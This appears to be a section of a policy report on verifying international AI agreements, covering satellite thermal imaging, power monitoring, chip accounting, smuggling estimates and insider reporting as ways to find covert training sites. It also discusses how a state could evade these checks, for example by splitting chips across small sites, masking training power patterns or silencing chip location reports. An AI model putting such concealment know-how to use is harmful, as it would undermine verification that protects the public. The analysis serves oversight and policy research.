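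### Heat seen from orbit

An ordinary photograph shows that a building has chillers. A thermal infrared image, which records the heat that surfaces give off, can show whether the chillers are running. That could help distinguish a working data centre from an empty or half-finished one. It might also reveal that a supposedly disused factory is giving off heat all night.

The best commercial thermal images are now fairly detailed. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, offers them with 3.5-metre pixels (*Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, 2026). A facility for 10,000 H100s, with 2,000 square metres of floor, would cover about 160 of these pixels. SatVu markets the images to investors who want to know when a new data centre starts operating, and says they can show this days or weeks before any public announcement.

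Each of these images covers only 16 square kilometres, so a single survey of China would take about 600,000 of them. High-resolution thermal imaging is better suited to checking suspected sites than to searching a country. Satellites that cover more ground record less detail. ECOSTRESS, a thermal sensor whose data NASA (2026) makes public, has 70-metre pixels, each more than twice the area of the 10,000-chip building. Any heat from the building would blend with heat from the car park and fields next to it.

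How often a satellite returns matters too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data centre might stand out because its temperature varies little over the day, as the chips and cooling run constantly. Checking this would require images from several times of day. The American satellite Landsat 9 photographs a given place only once every 16 days, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). The MODIS sensor on NASA's Terra satellite passes at about 10:30 every morning and evening, but its pixels are between 250 and 1,000 metres across. A government's own satellites may provide both detail and frequent images, but the public cannot know how well they do so.

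A dispute about warming around data centres shows that coarse images can easily mislead. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) used MODIS data on a 500-metre grid to compare ground temperatures before and after data centres opened. It found average warming of about 2°C at the sites and 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away. If waste heat caused the warming, searchers could look for unexplained warm patches.

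Heat from the data centres probably didn't cause the warming that the study measured. The data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute replied that concrete roofs and car parks alone could account for it. The firm added that the data centres in the study used only 10 to 20 MW and powered up gradually, and that their heat rises in a plume instead of spreading evenly over the land. Even if 20 MW did spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, it would add only about 0.3 watts per square metre, whereas midday sunlight can deliver about 1,000. The study may therefore have measured the effect of replacing fields with buildings, which would be much the same for a new shopping centre.

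Thick cloud is a further obstacle because it blocks thermal infrared radiation, although SatVu advertises monitoring that works "regardless of weather". Marinoni and colleagues had to average their data over whole months, partly to fill gaps left by clouds. Monthly averages are acceptable in a climate study but would be a serious weakness for an analyst trying to establish whether a site was active on a particular day.

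Many other industrial sites are also hot. SatVu's own example of a data centre is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where computers turn electricity into heat just as they would at an AI site. A thermal image can show that the mine's equipment is under load, but neither it nor an ordinary picture can show what the computers are calculating.

### Where the 10 MW threshold comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. The figure comes from a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures, that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below. The sample included only four smaller sites, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

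This is very little evidence for a number that a treaty might depend on. The largest site that the classifier missed used 3.2 MW, and the sample had nothing between that and 10 MW, so the classifier's true limit could be anywhere between those two figures. Four misses also can't show that sites of 1 or 3 MW always escape detection, particularly with a better classifier or sharper images.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites the perfect score above 10 MW covered, which makes it hard to interpret. If there were 10, a program that would find only 74% of such sites in the long run would still have a 5% chance of finding all of them. With 30 sites, a program would need a long-run rate of about 90% to have the same chance. They also don't say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters because a program that labelled every large building a data centre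 would also have had a perfect score.

A classifier can recognise a data centre in a picture of the right place much more easily than it can find one in a whole province. FAS describes automatic detection over large areas as still mostly conceptual, because it would need a great many training pictures and because data centres are so hard to tell from other industrial buildings. A program that performed well on Clymer's sample could still be of little use in a national search.

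Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They list their reliance on a single analysis as a limitation and say the analysis doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, since more effort or an intelligence agency's secret methods might reveal smaller sites. The 10 MW figure is best read as a rough guide to the size of site that researchers using open sources can recognise when nobody is hiding it.

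### Why smaller sites blend in

A better argument for a threshold of roughly this size comes from the kind of cooling equipment engineers buy, and it doesn't depend on the classifier.

At 10,000 H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten expect rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The building can be quite small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings with more than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A group of towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore look odd, but the same towers next to a large factory would attract much less attention.

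A facility with 1,000 H100e, or about 1 MW, usually uses an air-cooled chiller on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same equipment. Central chillers serve only 3% of American commercial buildings, but these include many of the larger ones and account for 19% of commercial floor space. An analyst would therefore have no particular reason to single out a building because it has a chiller.

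A facility as small as 100 H100e has no distinctive features. Its computers fit in a container, and the outdoor condensers look like those of ordinary commercial air conditioning. Similar packaged air-conditioning units appear on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper images wouldn't help much, because the condensers would still look ordinary.

Much larger sites can also lack visible cooling. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Assuming half a kilowatt per chip, 20,000 of them would draw 10 MW. Amazon wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and analysts could still recognise its buildings in Mississippi because they already knew the design, but a secret project could use an unfamiliar one. Epoch AI does expect buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as racks use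 more power.

Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore much more cautious about owners who actively conceal a site. They think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Disguise could remove the visual clues, on-site generation could keep the site out of a utility's records, and there are enough chips with no known owner to fill a site of that size. They note that nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well those agencies do when they combine all their methods. Their paper doesn't show that a state could hide such a site either, and they describe active concealment as under-investigated.

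Some plans for an AI treaty already make this distinction between large and small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan treats giant data centres as hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Investigators would trace the remaining chips through the manufacturers' customer records.

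### What electricity use adds

A utility can see how much power a customer uses each hour, which a satellite usually can't. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, while a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. In principle, someone could find a training site by searching billing records for large, flat loads, even if the building looked like a warehouse.

Plenty of other customers have flat loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 1 kW per chip, that is as much power as a site with 75,000 H100s uses. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and ordinary data centres also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide,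 which probably leaves out many in China.

This list is still manageable. With the utilities' help, investigators could visit every site in a country with a large, steady power draw and check for equipment that explains it, such as a smelter. At 1 MW, the list would also include large hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, where Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive power signature, the load would resemble those of mid-sized commercial customers, of which the United States has millions.

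A state that is secretly training AI is unlikely to give a rival its utility records. The rival could try to steal them, or look for new substations and power lines in satellite pictures. A substation's size roughly indicates how much power it can deliver, as at Memphis, but not how much it is delivering or when. Electricity monitoring is therefore much more useful to inspectors who have access under a treaty than to a country planning a strike without such a treaty.

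A site with its own power plant wouldn't appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that government policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make this arrangement normal. But a power plant is visible. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks and air filters that an analyst can count in a clear image, and their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases.

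Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, detected this pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour, in pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres. A single observation can be too noisy to show the plume, so they combined two weeks of observations at a time, rotating each to align the wind directions, and subtracted the pollution from before the plant opened. They corrected their estimates by comparing the method's results for seven other power plants with readings from monitors at those plants.

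The plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. From March to August 2026 it averaged about 870, roughly 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour that Gauld and colleagues expected from the permit for the permanent turbines. SpaceXAI had continued to rely on temporary turbines, most of which lacked the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not have detected the plant's emissions if they had been only as high as expected.

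The result concerns a plant with up to 1,771 MW of installed turbines, far more than a covert project would likely need. Gauld and colleagues estimated that the uncontrolled turbines emitted 0.93 grams for each kilowatt-hour of capacity. At that rate, a 50 MW plant with no pollution controls would emit about 47 kilograms an hour, the level they could not detect, and a 10 MW plant would emit only about 9. They also knew where the plant was and had clean data from before it started. This method would probably not find a smaller plant at an unknown location.

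### False alarms

Suppose a country has 5 million commercial buildings and 10 of them contain a secret AI site. A program examines a picture of every building and correctly flags nine of the ten. These figures are invented, but they show why the program's false-alarm rate matters. With so few sites among so many buildings, even a low rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

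| Ordinary buildings wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged building is a real site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 1 in 57 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 7 |

A program that clears 999 of every 1,000 ordinary buildings would still leave investigators with about 5,000 flagged buildings, nearly all of them ordinary. If 20 analysts each checked one building a day, they would need about 250 days, and some of the buildings would have changed by the time they finished. A state that bombed a flagged building without checking it first would almost certainly hit something other than a covert training facility.

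A second test would shorten the list. Suppose thermal images show steady heat at 90% of the real sites and 5% of the false alarms. Of the 5,009 flagged buildings, about 258 would remain, and eight of those would be real. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about combining satellite pictures with power records, which they regard as independent sources of evidence. But these sources are only partly independent. A cryptocurrency mine also has cooling equipment, steady heat and a flat load, so a building that wrongly passes one test is more likely than average to pass the next.

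The problem is much smaller for large sites. If the searchers care only about loads above 10 MW and can identify them, they might start with a few thousand places instead of 5 million. Even if a tenth of 3,000 ordinary sites still looked suspicious after every remote test, a large intelligence agency could investigate the remaining 300. This may be the best reason to think that the search gets much easier above roughly 10 MW, even if the classifier's exact threshold is wrong.

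### How to measure the real threshold

Researchers could replace the 10 MW estimate with a measured one by running a blind test. One team would choose a large region and compile a secret list of the data centres in it, using utility records and site visits. A second team would search satellite pictures of the whole region, without being told how many data centres there are, and list the locations it found with a level of confidence for each. Sites in public databases shouldn't count towards the score, since the searchers might recognise them.

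The region would need enough sites of each size, for example 1 to 3 MW, 3 to 10 MW, 10 to 30 MW and above. If the searchers found all 29 sites in a size range, the organisers could be 95% confident that the method finds at least 90% of comparable sites. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, the searchers would have to find 59 sites without missing any. The region should also contain many cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, hospitals and smelters. To support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, the searchers would have to check about 300,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm.

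The organisers would still learn little about concealment from a test of undisguised sites. To study concealment, they would need a third team to disguise some of the sites and try to defeat the searchers. That team could use electric heaters instead of AI chips, because heaters that drew the same power would need the same cooling. This would save money, since computing equipment accounts for about two thirds of the cost of a data centre. The organisers could then repeat the test, giving the searchers thermal images the second time and electricity records the third, to learn how much each helps. An intelligence agency may already have run a similar test on its own territory, but no agency has published a result.

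## How many chips could go missing

Satellite pictures and electricity records become much less useful below about 10 MW, but a count of AI chips can still limit the size of a secret project. That limit depends on how many chips could go missing.

### Why chips are easier to count than buildings

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can yet match its scale or yield.

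Inspectors can check one company's records against another's. Each model of chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks. If memory makers shipped enough stacks for a million chips but packaging plants reported packaging only 900,000, inspectors would know to ask about the difference, although faulty parts would explain some of it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently make frontier chips in secret, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide. That could change if a dangerous project needed only simpler chips, but they expect the factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, and it is still unclear whether enough of those could break an agreement.

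### Subtracting from 20 million

The number of chips that could have been hidden is at most the number ever made minus the number whose whereabouts are known. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate this limit using Epoch AI's figures, which put total production at 20.2 million H100e.

| | H100e | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
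| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Smaller owners and unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Located at a mapped site (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3 million | 15% |

The bound on how many chips could go missing depends on which chips count as known. Subtracting only the chips at mapped sites leaves 17 million H100e whose locations are unknown, and even in December 2026 Epoch AI's map lacked around half of the world's AI computing. Subtracting every chip with a named owner leaves 4.5 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave on the order of a million.

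A million H100e is nearly the computing power of Colossus 2. Nobody thinks one secret site holds all of it. Much of it probably belongs to small cloud companies and universities that nobody has surveyed, and some of the chips will have broken or been scrapped. But a hidden project with several hundred thousand H100e would still be consistent with the public figures.

Better tracing would help only up to a point, because the number of missing chips is a small difference between two large numbers, the chips produced and the chips accounted for. A 5% error in Epoch AI's production estimate would change the number missing by about a million in either direction. To notice that 10,000 H100e were gone, enough to fill a 10 MW site, inspectors would need a count accurate to 0.05%. Factory records could be that accurate for new chips, but probably not for chips sold years ago.

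A government that wants a secret project can also use chips with a named owner if it can give orders to that owner. The subtraction therefore works best against a country that owns few chips and worst against the United States and China.

### What smuggling reveals about chip tracking

US export controls are, in effect, a test of how well a country can keep track of its chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so each restricted chip that arrives there without permission has evaded those controls. In *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), Epoch AI estimated how many chips had reached China this way.

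The analysts estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once as they left legitimate suppliers and again as dealers sold them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both points, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected the cases that prosecutors or journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power. In one, the US Department of Justice accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. Because some of these chips may never have reached China, Epoch AI counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allowed for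 the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips arrived. It also assumed that reports in general are about 80% accurate.

The analysts then had to estimate what share of smuggling prosecutors and reporters detect. Their median assumption was 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimated total more than any individual case does. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

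The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges, roughly 75 dealers with 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips, and a few very large dealers would push the total higher. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom a journalist could find. The median for both years was about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

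Combining the two, with more weight on the first, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Epoch AI also estimates that the yearly flow tripled, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its own count of dealers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

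Later reporting suggests that the true figure may be towards the upper end. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites an account in *The Information* that one broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than in all the cases in Epoch AI's database combined. The account comes from two people who know the broker, and the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

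### Export controls as an alarm

Even if all the alleged cases are real, they account for less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate. Customs records on their own reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value of the Supermicro case.

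Detection also tends to come late. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can trace earlier deals, so Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate than for some other kinds of smuggling. Tracing past deals helps in estimating a total but is much less useful for stopping a project. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors brought the charges in March 2026. At the average price per H100e for the whole case, those servers held about 29,000 H100e. In the ten months before the charges, that many chips could have done more computation than was used to train Grok 4. Officials knew sooner than the public did, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the indictment, but the servers had already gone.

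A treaty could do better than this, because American officials have no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers there have little to fear. But smuggling is in one respect easier to detect than a secret state project would be, because dealers have to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters found them. A government acquiring chips for itself could use one discreet supplier or take them from its own companies, leaving no market to observe.

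The Megaspeed case also shows how hard it can be to account for chips even when the seller helps. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were in the warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether the other 50,000 chips went missing or sat in storage.

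### What a government could hold back from a treaty

The supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* considers a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips under joint inspection, and China secretly sets some aside. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing this way without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The range is an 80% interval, so by this estimate there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

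The estimate assumes that both governments are competent and that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement. A government that saw the agreement coming for three years could probably hide more. A project within the estimated range could still leave strong hints, such as a supplier whose books don't balance, so China could safely hide less if the United States were willing to act on hints.

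The AI Futures planners expect inspectors to account for 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, which would leave 1.5% missing. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips already smuggled into China is higher, at about 3% of the world total. But most smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, and their owners might declare them if the Chinese government signed a treaty and told them to. The 1.5% covers only chips that the government keeps hiding after inspectors arrive.

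The same percentage also amounts to more chips as the world's stock grows. Of the 20.2 million H100e in Koopmanschap and Barten's accounting, 0.1% to 1.4% would be 20,000 to 280,000. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100e. The same percentages would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project, and in the scenario the hidden project has about 500,000.

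The planners can tolerate a leak of this size because they care about how fast a hidden project could advance compared with everyone else. They estimate that AI research with a tenth of the computing power is about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. By their calculation, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and the inspected projects would keep growing during that time. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would halt advanced training altogether, so a hidden project of the same size would soon be ahead of everyone.

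The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It thinks further work could improve the analysis a good deal. The range is best treated as a considered guess, since no government has ever tried to hide chips from inspectors under such an agreement.

### Where 500,000 chips would fit

An owner who hides 500,000 H100e from an auditor must also supply them with power, and the amount needed depends on the type of chip.

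| Type of chip | Power per H100e | Total for 500,000 H100e | Number of 10 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 kW | 500 MW | 50 |
| Newer American chips, as at Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 425 MW | 43 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | about 2 kW | about 1,000 MW | about 100 |

If they were kept in one place, any of these quantities of chips would make one of the largest AI data centres in the world, and Epoch AI's satellite methods would have a good chance of finding it. If the owner split the chips into 10 MW sites, each site would be near the size at which those methods start to be unreliable. But the owner would need between 43 and 100 buildings, each with its own power connection, cooling and staff, and would have to keep all of them secret. Whether chips divided in this way could train one model together is a separate engineering problem.

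At the same 1 kW per H100e, Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips would fill between 29 and 160 sites of 10 MW each. Older chips would need more sites, because it takes about three A100s, from the Nvidia generation before the H100, to match one H100. Some of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s.

### Chips made in China

American sales records don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can produce them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that compute comes from domestic chips and from computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

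That range spans 3 million H100e, six times the size of the hidden project in the AI Futures scenario. An outsider who doesn't know whether China has two million or four million can't tell from a count that half a million are missing.

The problem would be much smaller with inspectors inside China. China has few factories that can make such chips, and inspectors could count the output there as they would at TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten follow Scher and colleagues in proposing that factories should stop production if inspectors can't track their output. A rival without inspectors would have to estimate output from the factories' imports or from spies.

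China's chip shortage would make a diversion somewhat easier for outsiders to notice. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes Chinese developers under heavy pressure from export controls, with models that may fall up to nine months behind their competitors'. Setting aside 500,000 H100e would take about 18% of the computing in ChinaTalk's central estimate. Companies that lost that much would have to delay models or turn customers away, and people would talk about it.

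### Checking a chip's location

One way to keep a count up to date is to have each chip report roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing would take at least 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, so it could not appear to be nearby. But someone who extracted the key could have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place.

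In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour such checks for enforcing export controls. They suit that purpose because a regulator mostly wants to know whether a chip is still in, say, Malaysia or has gone to China.

A circle with a radius of 500 kilometres covers more than twice the area of Germany, so an air force would need a much more precise location. More servers would narrow the area, but the estimate would stay rough because fibre rarely runs in a straight line and equipment along the way adds delays. In any case, the owner of a secret project would stop its chips from answering the servers.

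That silence would still be informative, because the regulator would know when each chip stopped responding and where it had last been. If 20,000 chips from one warehouse all stopped responding in the same week, investigators would have a good lead. The signal would be much weaker if the chips stopped a few at a time, since some chips are always broken, switched off or being moved. If that were true of 1% of 20 million chips at any moment, 200,000 would be unresponsive for ordinary reasons. The system would never have included smuggled chips that lack the feature, or Chinese chips unless China joined.

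### Using chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on chips outside China. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips because they never entered China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

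The United States tightened this rule on 19 November 2026. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licence applications should give American officials a better list of who uses which data centre, but the list will be accurate only if owners know and admit who their customers are. C4ADS describes Megaspeed's owners as a network of people who may have ties to China.

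The rule might also make smuggling worse. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia may try to buy smuggled ones in China, where American officials have far less chance of tracking them.

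Rented chips are the easiest to disable because the host government can order the data centre to cut off the customer's access or shut off the power, without anyone having to bomb a third country. As at any declared data centre, it is difficult to know which customer's work is forbidden.

### From missing chips to a place

Even a perfect count can't name a place, so investigators need other evidence to get from missing chips to a building.

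Electricity supply can help rule out places where missing chips might be running. Grunewald reports that OBON, a firm in Bangkok, received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in the Supermicro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 MW, and all of Thailand's data centres together have a capacity of only a few hundred MW. It was therefore doubtful that most of the servers were running in Thailand, but the comparison does not show where they went.

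Finished models can also provide evidence that a developer has used restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 investigation by Will DePue, examined models published by Chinese companies. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. DePue searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts, and DePue confirmed two of the matches on physical chips. The traces show only what hardware created the initial weights, though the same machines probably did the training. The traces can't show whether those machines were in Shanghai or Malaysia, and a secret project wouldn't publish its weights.

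A facility's location sometimes becomes known before its chips are found. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* relays a Bloomberg investigation into plans to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at a new facility in Xinjiang, in far western China. Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people involved in or familiar with US government investigations of chip smuggling, and none said they had known of the project, though an intelligence agency may have known more. There was no explanation of how the companies would get the chips. At 1 kW per chip, the facility would draw about 115 MW, so anyone who knew its location could use satellites to check whether the buildings were finished and the cooling was running.

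## Whether the intelligence would be good enough to justify a strike

Even if satellites showed the cooling running at the planned site in Xinjiang, they couldn't show whether its computers were training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues consider it a large step from finding a data centre to finding out what it does.

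Small doubts about a target add up. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a building contains AI chips. If it does, they are 90% sure that the chips are training a model, and if so, 90% sure that the training is forbidden. If all of that is true, they are 90% sure that the chips will still be there when the missiles arrive. The chance that all four judgements are right is only about 66%.

### Telling training from other uses

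During training, the chips repeatedly pause together to exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second. This pattern is visible if the power is measured closely enough. Inference doesn't produce it, because users' requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the pattern and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

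Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the beat. The only one that worked well was to vary widely how much work the chips do in each cycle. The best version hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of such runs. A small model trained on this irregular schedule also needed 93% more computing to become as good as one trained normally.

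In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This result and the facility-wide one are both better than expected from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which describes this kind of classification as difficult against a state determined to cheat. However, the facility-wide evidence is all simulated. An alarm also shows only that power use has a regular cycle, which some other programs produce too, and it doesn't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

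Like other electricity monitoring, these methods mostly help inspectors who have access to the site. The meter has to read a cable there at least twice a second, and the operator must not be able to tamper with it. Stolen utility records wouldn't be enough, because an hourly reading averages over about 3,600 cycles. Unless a spy can attach a meter, evidence of what the computers are doing has to come from people, purchases or intercepted messages.

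### People who know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in published papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret site would add builders, maintenance staff, guards, suppliers and the officials who ordered it. Some might not know that the project was illegal but could still contradict the government's account, for instance by mentioning an undeclared building.

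The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each person has a 1 in 500 chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63% with 500 people and about 10% with 50. Baker and colleagues therefore worry about a state that uses a small, carefully vetted group, and they expect human sources to become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering.

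Even closely guarded secrets tend to leak. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). But leaked information doesn't necessarily reach the state that most needs it. Soviet spies infiltrated the project, while Germany never learned how far it had advanced.

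Informants may also come forward too late. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least 90% of whom were insiders. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A covert project with 100,000 H100s could train a model like Grok 4 in about two months, so it would finish long before it was stopped if exposing it took as long as in those cases. Construction would give informants more time, because workers would be on the site for months or years before training began.

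The sample probably makes whistleblowing look more dependable than it is, because it includes only people who succeeded in reporting wrongdoing, and 73% of the cases were in the United States. More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and an engineer at a secret Chinese or Russian site might expect much worse. But the most common industry in the sample was intelligence, so people in very secretive organisations do sometimes speak out.

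A treaty could make it safer for employees to talk to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring employees to make regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. If everyone's visit lasted equally long, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. They also suggest paying rewards only after other evidence confirms an allegation, because money may tempt people to invent one. Defectors are similarly tempted, since a good story can help them get asylum.

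### Purchases, messages and inspections

A secret site has to buy transformers, pumps, cooling equipment and network switches as well as chips. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise*, an account of a two-year project with C4ADS, describes how illegal traders in nuclear equipment leave traces in public records despite using front companies and forged documents. Concealment can create further traces. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a state that hides a data centre underwater has to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres.

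Purchases are better evidence of a building's contents than of its purpose. An order for liquid cooling suggests densely packed computers, but a commercial cloud company would place the same order. Intercepted messages can be more specific. An engineer's complaint about a crashed training run would be stronger evidence of AI training than purchase records, provided that analysts knew which building the engineer meant and that the message wasn't a deliberate deception.

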